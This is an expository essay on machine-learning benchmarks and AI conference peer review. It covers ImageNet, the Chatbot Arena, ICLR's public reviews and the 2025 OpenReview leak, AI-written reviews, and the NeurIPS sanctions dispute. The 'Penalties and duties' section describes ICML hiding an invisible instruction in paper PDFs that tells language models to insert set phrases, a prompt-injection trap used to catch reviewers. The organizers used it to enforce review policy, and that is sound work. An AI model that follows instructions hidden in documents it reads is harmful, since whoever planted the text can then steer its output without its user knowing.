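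Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained most of the drop in accuracy on the new test set in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht's team had tried to make the two sets equally difficult by matching the share of workers who agreed that a picture fitted its label. With only a few workers per picture, that share depended partly on luck, so some of the pictures chosen were less clear than they seemed. Engstrom's team measured the share more carefully and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost unexplained.

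Other evidence suggests that repeated use of a test does less harm than textbook writers feared. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a commercial platform. Teams could check their standing on one test set as often as the rules allowed, but a second, unused set decided the winner. The researchers found little sign of serious overfitting, meaning that few teams had tuned their systems to the first set at the expense of the second. For a stricter check on ImageNet, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures meant to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist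 Moritz Hardt.

So a benchmark of this kind can show which of two methods is better, but a statement such as "computers recognize images with 95% accuracy" means little unless it names the test. Barocas and colleagues add that the contest needed everyone to use the same pictures, because if every laboratory had built its own test from the same instructions, accidental differences between the tests would have outweighed the differences between the methods.

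### How public benchmarks fail

Hardt argues that these reassuring results belong to a period when everyone trained on the same data. Developers of language models collect text from all over the web, where test questions and their answers also circulate, often in copies that are hard to find. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3 reports that the company tried to remove test material from the training data, but a programming error left some in. By the time the company noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much, so it could only estimate the effect.

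Training on similar material can raise a model's score even if the model never saw the exact questions. Hardt compares this to an exam taken by two students, the weaker of whom has crammed. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before the test. Evaluators can do this with downloadable models, but with closed ones only if the developer allows it. Another remedy is to write new questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, though the strongest did almost as well.

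Developers can also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, seemed safe from memorization because its users bring their own questions. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies had been testing unreleased versions in private, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 such versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

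Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−17/400)) ≈ 52.4%

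of the votes in a direct comparison. The gap was well within the margin of error for both copies, yet a company allowed to keep only the higher score would have gained four places by chance.

Private testing also gave the companies users' questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its success rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Volunteers had provided the questions and votes, and the companies with the most entries benefited most from them.

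Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. The Arena's organizers disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer may submit more versions. That answers the complaint about favouritism better than the one about hidden scores, because hiding scores would still bias the results if every developer did it. Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

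Finally, a benchmark stops being useful once the best systems make almost no mistakes on it. ImageNet's organizers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%. A trained human's error is about 5%, though that estimate comes mainly from one person who practised first. Two papers from 2020 then cast doubt on the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that ordinary people could not, on average, tell the best models' answers from the official labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that people shown both the models' answers and the official labels preferred the models' answers on average. At that point, a higher score may only mean that a system has learned the labellers' habits.

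Harder questions postpone this, but few people can mark the answers. Evaluators can use one model to mark another's answers, but Hardt notes that models give their own answers higher marks. Statistical methods can correct for this using a small number of human judgments. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

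### Keeping the questions secret

ImageNet's organizers published the test pictures and hid only the labels. Many evaluators of language models now also hide the questions to keep them out of training data. Keeping questions hidden is harder with closed models, because the evaluator normally has to send them to the developer and trust it not to store them.

When a test is private, outsiders have to trust the evaluator. All the main criticisms of ImageNet came from people who could examine it. Recht's team had the original instructions, Engstrom's team could reassess both sets of pictures, and others could inspect the labels and find faults. Scale AI at first kept its arithmetic problems private. The company reported that its checks found them no harder than the public ones, but nobody else could repeat those checks, and a difference in difficulty had accounted for most of the fall in scores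 with ImageNet.

An evaluator may also depend on the companies whose models it tests. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept almost entirely private. A month later OpenAI announced a record score on it, and Epoch then disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not confirm that it kept to the agreement, or see whether the problems its model solved were the easier ones.

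Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of questions, having a second organization rerun the test, or releasing the whole set once they have replaced it, so that others can look for errors afterwards. But replacing a set means paying experts to write new questions, which have to get harder as the models improve. A small research group can't easily afford that, so it may have to rely on money from the developers it evaluates.

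## ICLR and OpenReview: peer review in public

A benchmark can rank two methods, but a reader has to judge whether a paper's finding is new and whether the experiments support it. In AI, unpaid reviewers at a few large conferences do most of this work. One of these, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has published its reviews on the website OpenReview since 2013, including those of rejected papers.

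### Why AI publishes through conferences

In most sciences, journal articles matter most, and conference talks mainly publicize them. Bengio observed in a blog post that machine learning has almost completely switched to conferences. A journal can send a paper back for revision several times, but a conference has to settle its program before the meeting. ICLR accepted submissions for its 2026 meeting until 24 September 2025 and aimed to announce decisions within about four months. Authors whose papers are rejected can soon submit them elsewhere. Bengio's group, for example, has a major deadline roughly every two months. Bengio thinks this pace makes students rush to publish their ideas because they fear someone else is working on the same thing.

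The conferences have grown rapidly. Attendance at NeurIPS rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,000 in 2025, according to NeurIPS. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. ICLR received 67 submissions in 2013 and 1,013 in 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, and 19,525 for 2026. Universities and companies use acceptance at these conferences to decide whom to hire and promote, so authors have a strong reason to keep submitting.

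### A paper's way through ICLR

After the 2025 deadline, reviewers had a week to bid, or mark the papers they wanted to review. Bids help match papers with people who understand them, but they also let a dishonest reviewer ask for a friend's paper. In investigations in 2024 and 2025, OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer and area chair profiles with fake identities. For this reason, NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025 and more on OpenReview's matching software, which probably caused some mismatches too.

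From 10 October to 1 November, ICLR's reviewers wrote their reviews without knowing the authors' names. ICLR asks them to summarize the paper, list its strong and weak points, and recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two main reasons. It tells them that a paper can deserve acceptance without beating the best benchmark score. On 11 November the reviews appeared on OpenReview, with the reviewers' names hidden. Authors could then reply and revise their papers, reviewers could change their scores, and members of the public could comment. ICLR had planned to continue this discussion until 3 December but stopped it early after names leaked.

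An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews, the replies and the paper itself and writes a recommendation. The recommendation does not have to follow the average score. Senior area chairs compare standards across area chairs and take the hardest cases to the program chairs, who run the whole process.

After decisions are made, OpenReview reveals who wrote every ICLR paper, including the rejected ones. ICLR considers this fair because people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to make the reviews of their rejected papers public.

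### What public reviews were meant to achieve

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio founded ICLR in 2012, partly as an experiment in publishing (KDnuggets, *The ICLR Experiment*, 2016). The plan went back to LeCun's 2009 pamphlet, *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, which proposed that authors post papers as soon as they finish them and that reviewers assess them in the open afterwards. Reviews would be citable publications, and readers would rate them. Reviewers got little credit for careful work and suffered little for careless work, but under LeCun's plan they would earn a reputation, the reward that Merton described for discoveries.

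LeCun also wanted to limit the damage from wrong rejections. Around 1998, two conferences rejected early versions of SIFT, David Lowe's method for finding matching points in different pictures. The 2004 journal version became the most cited paper in engineering the year after it appeared. If the early papers had been public, researchers could still have read them without the conferences' approval.

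The computer scientists who built OpenReview tried it at ICLR in 2013. Soergel, Saunders and McCallum (2013), in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review*, report that the 67 papers received 178 reviews. Nine papers also drew comments from people with no connection to the conference, one of whom found an important error in a proof, which the authors then corrected. Soergel and colleagues acknowledge that openness could also do harm, because reviewers, especially young ones, might fear retribution for a negative review. ICLR kept reviewers anonymous.

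The plan has worked only in part. Anonymity protects reviewers but makes it hard for them to build the reputations LeCun had in mind. When researchers had a language model mark 4,244 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, ICLR's scored slightly higher for correctness and completeness. That is consistent with LeCun's argument, although the two conferences differ in other ways. LeCun was too optimistic about bad papers. He predicted that few people would post them because posting a paper brings no credit by itself. But acceptance at ICLR brings a great deal of credit, and a weak paper has some chance of being accepted.

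### How much luck there is in an acceptance

NeurIPS has measured that chance twice by having separate committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the program chairs of the 2014 conference, describe the earlier experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers randomly into two groups, and split the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered every subject. Neither committee saw the other's reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee chose to accept it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

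| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that drew papers by lot at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5% would disagree about

2 × 0.235 × 0.765 ≈ 36%

of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

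NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, again about a tenth of its submissions. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0%, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had grown about fivefold since the first experiment, but its decisions had not become noticeably less consistent. The analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

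Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores, which they split into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

Across about 6,000 scores, the variance was 1.28 for quality on which reviewers agree, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Organizers can correct for leniency by comparing all the scores a reviewer gives. The remaining variance is split about equally between agreed quality and personal opinion. With only three or four reviewers per paper, these opinions do not reliably average out.

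A single acceptance is therefore real but weak evidence that a paper is good. In 2014, Committee 1 accepted 50% of the papers that Committee 2 had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. These results are close to what would happen if every committee rejected the weaker half of the papers and tossed a coin for each of the others. Two such committees would each accept 25% of the papers, disagree about 25%, and reject half of each other's choices. Real reviewers do more than toss coins, and other rules would also fit, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a conference picks out the best quarter of its submissions.

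Citation data support the same conclusion. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citation counts seven years later. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are an imperfect measure of worth. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, however, higher-scoring papers did get more citations. Reviewers seem to be better at recognizing weak papers than at choosing among good ones.

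The luck in acceptance decisions also adds to reviewers' work. If one in six rejected papers would have been accepted by another committee, authors have reason to submit a rejected paper unchanged to the next conference, where another three or four people have to read it.

### ICLR 2026 in numbers

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four per reviewer. If each review took four hours, that is about 305,000 hours of unpaid work. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, rejected 8,408 after review and turned away 779 for breaking its rules, while authors withdrew 5,042. These categories add up to 59 more than the number of submissions, perhaps because a few papers fall into two of them.

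ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4%, and its wording suggests that this is the share of accepted papers among those that received a decision. In fact it is the share among all valid submissions:

5,355 ÷ 19,525 ≈ 27.4%, but

5,355 ÷ 13,763 ≈ 38.9% of the papers that received a decision.

Both rates are useful if readers know which one they are looking at. Authors often withdraw a paper after seeing poor reviews, in effect accepting a rejection early, so 27.4% better describes the odds for a new submission. The higher rate applies only to papers that are not withdrawn. It will be much higher at a conference where authors withdraw readily than at one where they wait for the decision, even if both apply the same standard.

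### The leak of November 2025

Public review at ICLR depends on keeping names secret while papers are under discussion. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a fault in OpenReview let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR later published a timeline of the incident.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR learns of the fault and alerts OpenReview |
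| 11:10 | OpenReview fixes it |
| 12:09 | ICLR hears that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions is circulating and asks websites to take it down |
| 13:00 | ICLR makes a public statement |
| 16:30 | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 17:47 | OpenReview makes a public statement |
| 28 November, 05:30 | ICLR finds that one user has named reviewers in public comments on 600 papers. It deletes the comments and suspends public commenting |
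| 10:00 | ICLR tells everyone involved that it will restore the earlier reviews and appoint new area chairs |
| 21:30 | OpenReview finishes restoring the reviews |
| 23:00 | Every paper has a new area chair |

OpenReview fixed the flaw within about an hour, but people had already copied the data. All the public copies that ICLR knew of were offline by 1 December, though nobody could delete the private ones. Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to make deals. Third parties harassed and threatened reviewers and offered them bribes. OpenReview's founders had worried about this kind of retribution in 2013, and it became possible when the protection they had chosen failed.

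ICLR had reports that somebody might have exploited the fault as early as 11 November, the day the discussion began. It could not tell which score changes since then were honest, so it returned all scores and review texts to their state on that day. The new area chairs, whose names the attackers did not know, read the original reviews and the discussion and estimated how it would have ended. ICLR judged that starting again with new reviewers, though cleaner, would overload them and disrupt other conferences. The reset was hard on authors who had spent two weeks persuading a sceptical reviewer, because they now depended on a new area chair to notice their progress in the discussion.

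ICLR reports in its retrospective that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. The similarity does suggest that the leak did not distort the conference as a whole, but it is little evidence about individual papers, because the NeurIPS experiments show that a conference can look quite normal overall while half of its acceptances depend on who did the reviewing. ICLR banned community members who had taken part in the abuse and rejected their papers, though many of the reported cases came from outsiders.

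The leak also affected other conferences on OpenReview. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its reviewing as very minor, since nearly all of its reviews were already final. HotCRP, a different platform, had a breach in January 2026. According to its *Security notice 202601* (2026), an attacker downloaded about 500 papers submitted to a computer security conference but could not see names or reviews.

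Three weeks after the leak, several prominent researchers appealed for donations to OpenReview in *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (Pineau, Precup and colleagues, 2025), and together pledged a million dollars. They point out that the nonprofit handled more than 278,000 submissions in 2025 for some 1,300 conferences and workshops, with less than a third of arXiv's staff. Many organizations that profit from AI research have never contributed, as we would expect from Arrow's argument.

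### Who writes the reviews

Nine days before the leak, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text published an analysis of ICLR's reviews, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Its program classified 15,899 reviews as wholly AI-written and found some use of AI in more than half of all reviews. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a language model for help with writing if they disclosed it. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics, both by presenting the model's opinion as their own and by revealing a confidential paper.

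Emi's company stood to gain from a high figure, so its test of the program matters. The company ran the program on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and it classified none as wholly AI-written. The company estimates that the program makes this error on about 1 in 10,000 human-written texts, which would mean about eight errors among ICLR's 76,139 reviews. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, errors would account for only about 760 of the 15,899 reviews classified as wholly AI-written.

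But the old reviews cannot show how the program classifies a review when the reviewer reads the paper, makes rough notes and has a model turn them into polished English. Such a review would express the reviewer's own judgment in text written largely by the model. Emi argues that many reviewers left the judgment to the model too, because AI-written reviews gave higher scores on average and polishing alone should not change a score. That is suggestive, but reviewers in a hurry may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI. The 21% figure is reasonable evidence that models wrote a large share of the reviews, but it does not establish how many reviewers failed to read the papers. A detector's result alone is not enough to justify punishing a reviewer.

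ICLR took a similar view. It says it ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classified as wholly AI-written, but left the chairs to decide whether a review was poor. It was stricter with papers that cited nonexistent publications. Software flagged suspect references, sometimes wrongly, for example when authors had translated a foreign title. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected those confirmed to contain invented references.

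Emi's company could do this study only because ICLR publishes its reviews. Anyone could download them through OpenReview from 11 November, while there was still time to act on the results. If a conference published reviews only for accepted papers, outsiders would see an unrepresentative sample months later, and if it published none, they would have to rely on complaints from individual authors. The day after the analysis appeared, ICLR credited its policy of public reviews with exposing problems that are "only visible at scale". The names that leaked later in the month were never part of the public record, so the leak is a reason to improve security, not to hide the reviews.

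### Penalties and duties

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers choose between a rule that banned language models and one that allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers checked whether reviewers kept to the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in the review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would usually submit both phrases.

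The organizers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers because the author responsible for reviewing on each paper's behalf was one of the 506. The rejections also penalized co-authors, who may have known nothing about the reviews. This evidence is much stronger than a detector's score, because a person inspected every match and the organizers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. But the trap misses anyone who retypes or rewrites the model's answer, and word of it spread early in the review period. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't contradict the 21% at ICLR, where the rules and detection method were different.

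Conferences have also made reviewing a condition of submitting. ICML requires those who submit a paper to provide a reviewer, and ICLR decides how much a person must review by how many papers they submit. Authors whose reviews are late cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Such rules can get reviews in on time, but a person who reviews only to avoid a penalty has little reason to do more than the minimum, and a chatbot makes the minimum easy to produce. The rules also work only on people who want to publish at the conference, which became a problem for NeurIPS when Chinese reviewers withdrew in 2026.

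About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as the rest. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review, and no more than 20 papers in total. Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, these limits apply to every co-author. A newcomer can still get around the one-paper limit by adding a co-author who is qualified to review but did none of the work, and ICLR has asked people to report such offers. The limit of 20 will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. It is too early to say whether either rule has improved the reviews.

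### Official AI reviews

In a trial at its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones in the first stage and had a model summarize the reviewers' discussions. According to BestHub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26*, the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day at under a dollar each. Surveyed authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including technical accuracy.

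This shows that a conference can afford such reviews and that many people find them useful, but a survey cannot show whether the conference accepted better papers as a result. Repeating the NeurIPS experiment and finding that committees with AI reviews agree more often would not be enough either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If the same model reviews every paper at every conference, it will make the same mistakes everywhere, and an unusual paper that it undervalues may no longer get a more sympathetic reader at the next conference.

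Other trials use a model without involving it in the decision. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors comments from a Google tool, usually within about half an hour, and the tool commented on about 4,500 papers. Only the authors saw the comments, so they could correct mistakes before a volunteer read the paper. For 2027, ICLR lets reviewers use AI to write or edit a review, but they must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The conference suggests that they consider submitting their own text instead.

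## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026: dependence on researchers across borders

AI conferences rely on papers and unpaid reviews from around the world, but each belongs to an organization that must obey a particular country's laws. In March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS, a nonprofit registered in California, announced that US law forbade it to accept papers from sanctioned institutions. The rule seemed to exclude Huawei and several other Chinese companies. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and four days after the announcement the foundation narrowed the rule and apologized.

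### From handbook to apology

NeurIPS published its handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, reproduces the original passage, which ruled out services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". The passage counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so the conference would not accept papers from these institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

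The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (Zhan, 2026) reports that the federation accused NeurIPS of politicizing academic exchange and asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or do any academic work for it, including reviewing. The federation said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences, which many Chinese universities consult when they assess researchers, if NeurIPS did not correct the rule. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal.

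Individual researchers, including some outside China, also protested. At least six publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020 and asked why no other major machine learning conference had such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no tie to any listed institution, refused to review. NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a legal requirement and said it was taking legal advice.

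On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, a large government-affiliated federation, stopped accepting applications for money to travel to NeurIPS 2026. In its *Statement* (2026), it also refused to count papers from that meeting as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. The sanction covered only one funder and one year's papers, and the association would still acknowledge a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it.

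NeurIPS reversed course later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication with its lawyers, which led it to link to a tool covering more restrictions than it had to follow. That explains the link, but not why the rule's wording excluded "sanctioned institutions" in general or why NeurIPS first defended the rule. The boycott probably hastened the reversal, but NeurIPS had other reasons to change the rule, since researchers elsewhere were also objecting and it went further than the law required.

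### Which list a company is on

The United States keeps several lists of foreign organizations, and the consequences of being listed can differ greatly from one list to another. Three of these lists are relevant here.

| List | Kept by | What it forbids | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List | Treasury | Almost any dealing by Americans, including services. They must also freeze the listed party's property | Militant groups, drug traffickers, some companies and institutes |
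| Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Sending controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Huawei, SMIC, many Chinese universities |

OFAC's tool searches both Treasury lists. Anyone who followed the link and searched for "Huawei" would find a match and could easily conclude that its researchers were barred, although the listing concerns only investors. The tool does not search the Entity List, which belongs to the Commerce Department, although WIRED reported that the database included it.

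Other reports confused the two Treasury lists. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly puts Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese companies on the SDN List. The corrected rule still excludes companies on that list, but these five are not on it and may submit papers.

The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only parties on the SDN List and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with them. It expressly admits institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. But it mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department.

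The SDN List includes research institutions, although press reports described it as mainly a list of terrorists and criminals. In August 2022 the United States added Skoltech, a Russian university active in machine learning, to it. The narrower rule therefore still excludes some scientists because of their employer, though far fewer than the original wording would have.

### What US law requires of a publisher

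Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president forbid dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress added an exemption, known as the Berman amendment, for the import and export of information and informational materials, and it extended the exemption in 1994. The exemption generally covers a finished paper, whoever wrote it.

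Conferences also handle unfinished papers, and OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist in full. In 2003, OFAC decided that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many journals, needed a licence to edit papers from Iran. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) recounts that OFAC reversed this decision in 2004, so IEEE journals could go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed countries. According to Caixin's digest, rewriting a paper or helping to write it could still be a forbidden service.

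Those decisions concerned countries under embargo, not institutions on the SDN List. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has decided whether reviewing a paper for a party on that list is a forbidden service. In the closest case, a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences if there were no financial transactions or technical assistance. NeurIPS would have trouble meeting the first condition because it requires at least one author of every accepted paper to register for the conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Taking a registration fee from a blocked university looks much more like an ordinary forbidden transaction than reviewing its paper does.

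So NeurIPS overstates how settled the law is when it calls peer review for these parties "strictly prohibited", but its caution is understandable. OFAC can impose a civil penalty of more than $300,000 for a single violation, even if the organization did not know it was breaking the rules. A conference that turns away a lawful paper faces no comparable penalty. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

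Scientists often appeal to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when the government was worried about the Soviet Union acquiring American technology. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It keeps such results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify the work if national security requires control.

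The directive does not solve NeurIPS's problem because it governs how federal agencies treat research they fund, and statutes override it, including the one behind the sanctions. Its principle also appears in the export control regulations, which leave published information and most fundamental research uncontrolled. But export controls mainly restrict what Americans send abroad, while the SDN List restricts whom they deal with. A published paper can therefore be free of export controls while sanctions still restrict dealings with its author's employer.

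### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

A similar dispute arose in 2019 over export controls. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, IEEE told its journal editors not to use the company's employees as reviewers or editors. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers. IEEE was concerned that sending reviewers a manuscript might count as exporting technology, because they see technical material before it is public.

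The China Computer Federation protested then too and suspended its cooperation with part of IEEE. The Commerce Department clarified that its rules did not bar Huawei employees from peer review. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, within days of the first protests.

In 2026 NeurIPS changed its rule without any such ruling from the government. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers the result more fragile than the one in 2019, because the foundation could change its reading of the law again if OFAC became stricter. That worry is fair for institutions on the SDN List, where the law is unclear, but less convincing for Huawei, because a ban on trading a company's shares does not forbid anyone to review its papers. No conference could prevent the government from moving Huawei to the SDN List, which would cause serious difficulty for the company's researchers.

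### How much NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers

Estimates of China's contribution vary widely because they count different things. The Economist, as cited by WIRED, found that roughly half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, including people who now work abroad. Tsinghua University in Beijing appeared on 390 papers, more than any other institution and about 7% of the total. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts the share of all mainland institutions at 12% to 15%, which is probably too low because Tsinghua alone would account for about half of that.

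Chinese institutions had about 40% of the poster papers at ICLR 2026 and American institutions had about 30%, according to *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* (SuanNi, 2026). These shares were reversed for the more selective oral presentations. SuanNi counts 5,000 papers for China and 3,785 for the United States, but ICLR accepted only 5,355 in all, so many papers must have been counted more than once, probably once for each institution involved. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals.

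Many Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that 47% of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. China is catching up as an employer, as its share was 11% in the think tank's 2019 edition.

Direct co-authorship is much less common. According to WIRED, US and Chinese researchers have largely kept working together on NeurIPS papers despite political tensions. Its earlier analysis found 141 joint papers among the 5,290 accepted in 2025 and 134 among 4,497 the year before, about 3% in both years. Most of the connection between the two countries therefore comes from people who moved from one to the other, and a count of joint papers misses them. Restrictions that make Chinese scientists feel unwelcome could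 do more damage than the small number of joint papers suggests.

NeurIPS does not publish its reviewers' nationalities, so the threat to reviewing is harder to measure. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions. If each paper needed four reviews, the average load would be

21,575 × 4 ÷ 21,921 ≈ 3.9 reviews per person.

If a third of the reviewers left but all the papers still arrived, the remaining reviewers would each have to write 5.9 reviews. If a third of the papers disappeared too, the load would return to 3.9. The China Computer Federation asked its researchers to withhold both papers and reviews, which could have made NeurIPS much smaller without overloading the remaining reviewers. Researchers who refuse to review but still submit papers cause a larger shortage of reviewers.

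### What less collaboration does to research

The First World War provides some of the best evidence on what happens when scientists lose contact across borders. Allied scientists kept their German and Austrian colleagues out of international conferences for years after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. The first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. This comparison helps separate the effect of losing foreign knowledge from the general damage of the war. But the break was far more complete than anything NeurIPS proposed, and scientists then had no preprint servers.

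More recent evidence suggests that the harm may fall unevenly. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, examined rising tension between the United States and China from 2016 to 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Researchers in China cited American work less but published about as much as before. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. These figures cover all of science, so the effect in AI may differ, but they give little support to the idea that separation mainly slows China.

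### Security and the direction of knowledge

American officials have serious reasons to worry about AI research that benefits China's armed forces. On the day NeurIPS apologized, Reuters reported, in a story listed by the Hoover Institution, that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips. A single university department can publish ordinary papers on language models and also do military work. When a conference accepts those papers, the university gets publicity, and its researchers receive expert criticism and meet potential collaborators.

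A ban on submissions is a poor way to stop the flow of knowledge. When Huawei publishes a paper, everyone else learns what Huawei found, while the company gets a few reviews and some prestige. If NeurIPS refused the paper, Huawei's engineers could still read every paper the conference accepted. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". IEEE's 2019 restriction made more sense as a security measure, because reviewers see manuscripts before publication. But it would help little at a conference whose authors often post their papers on arXiv before the reviews are in.

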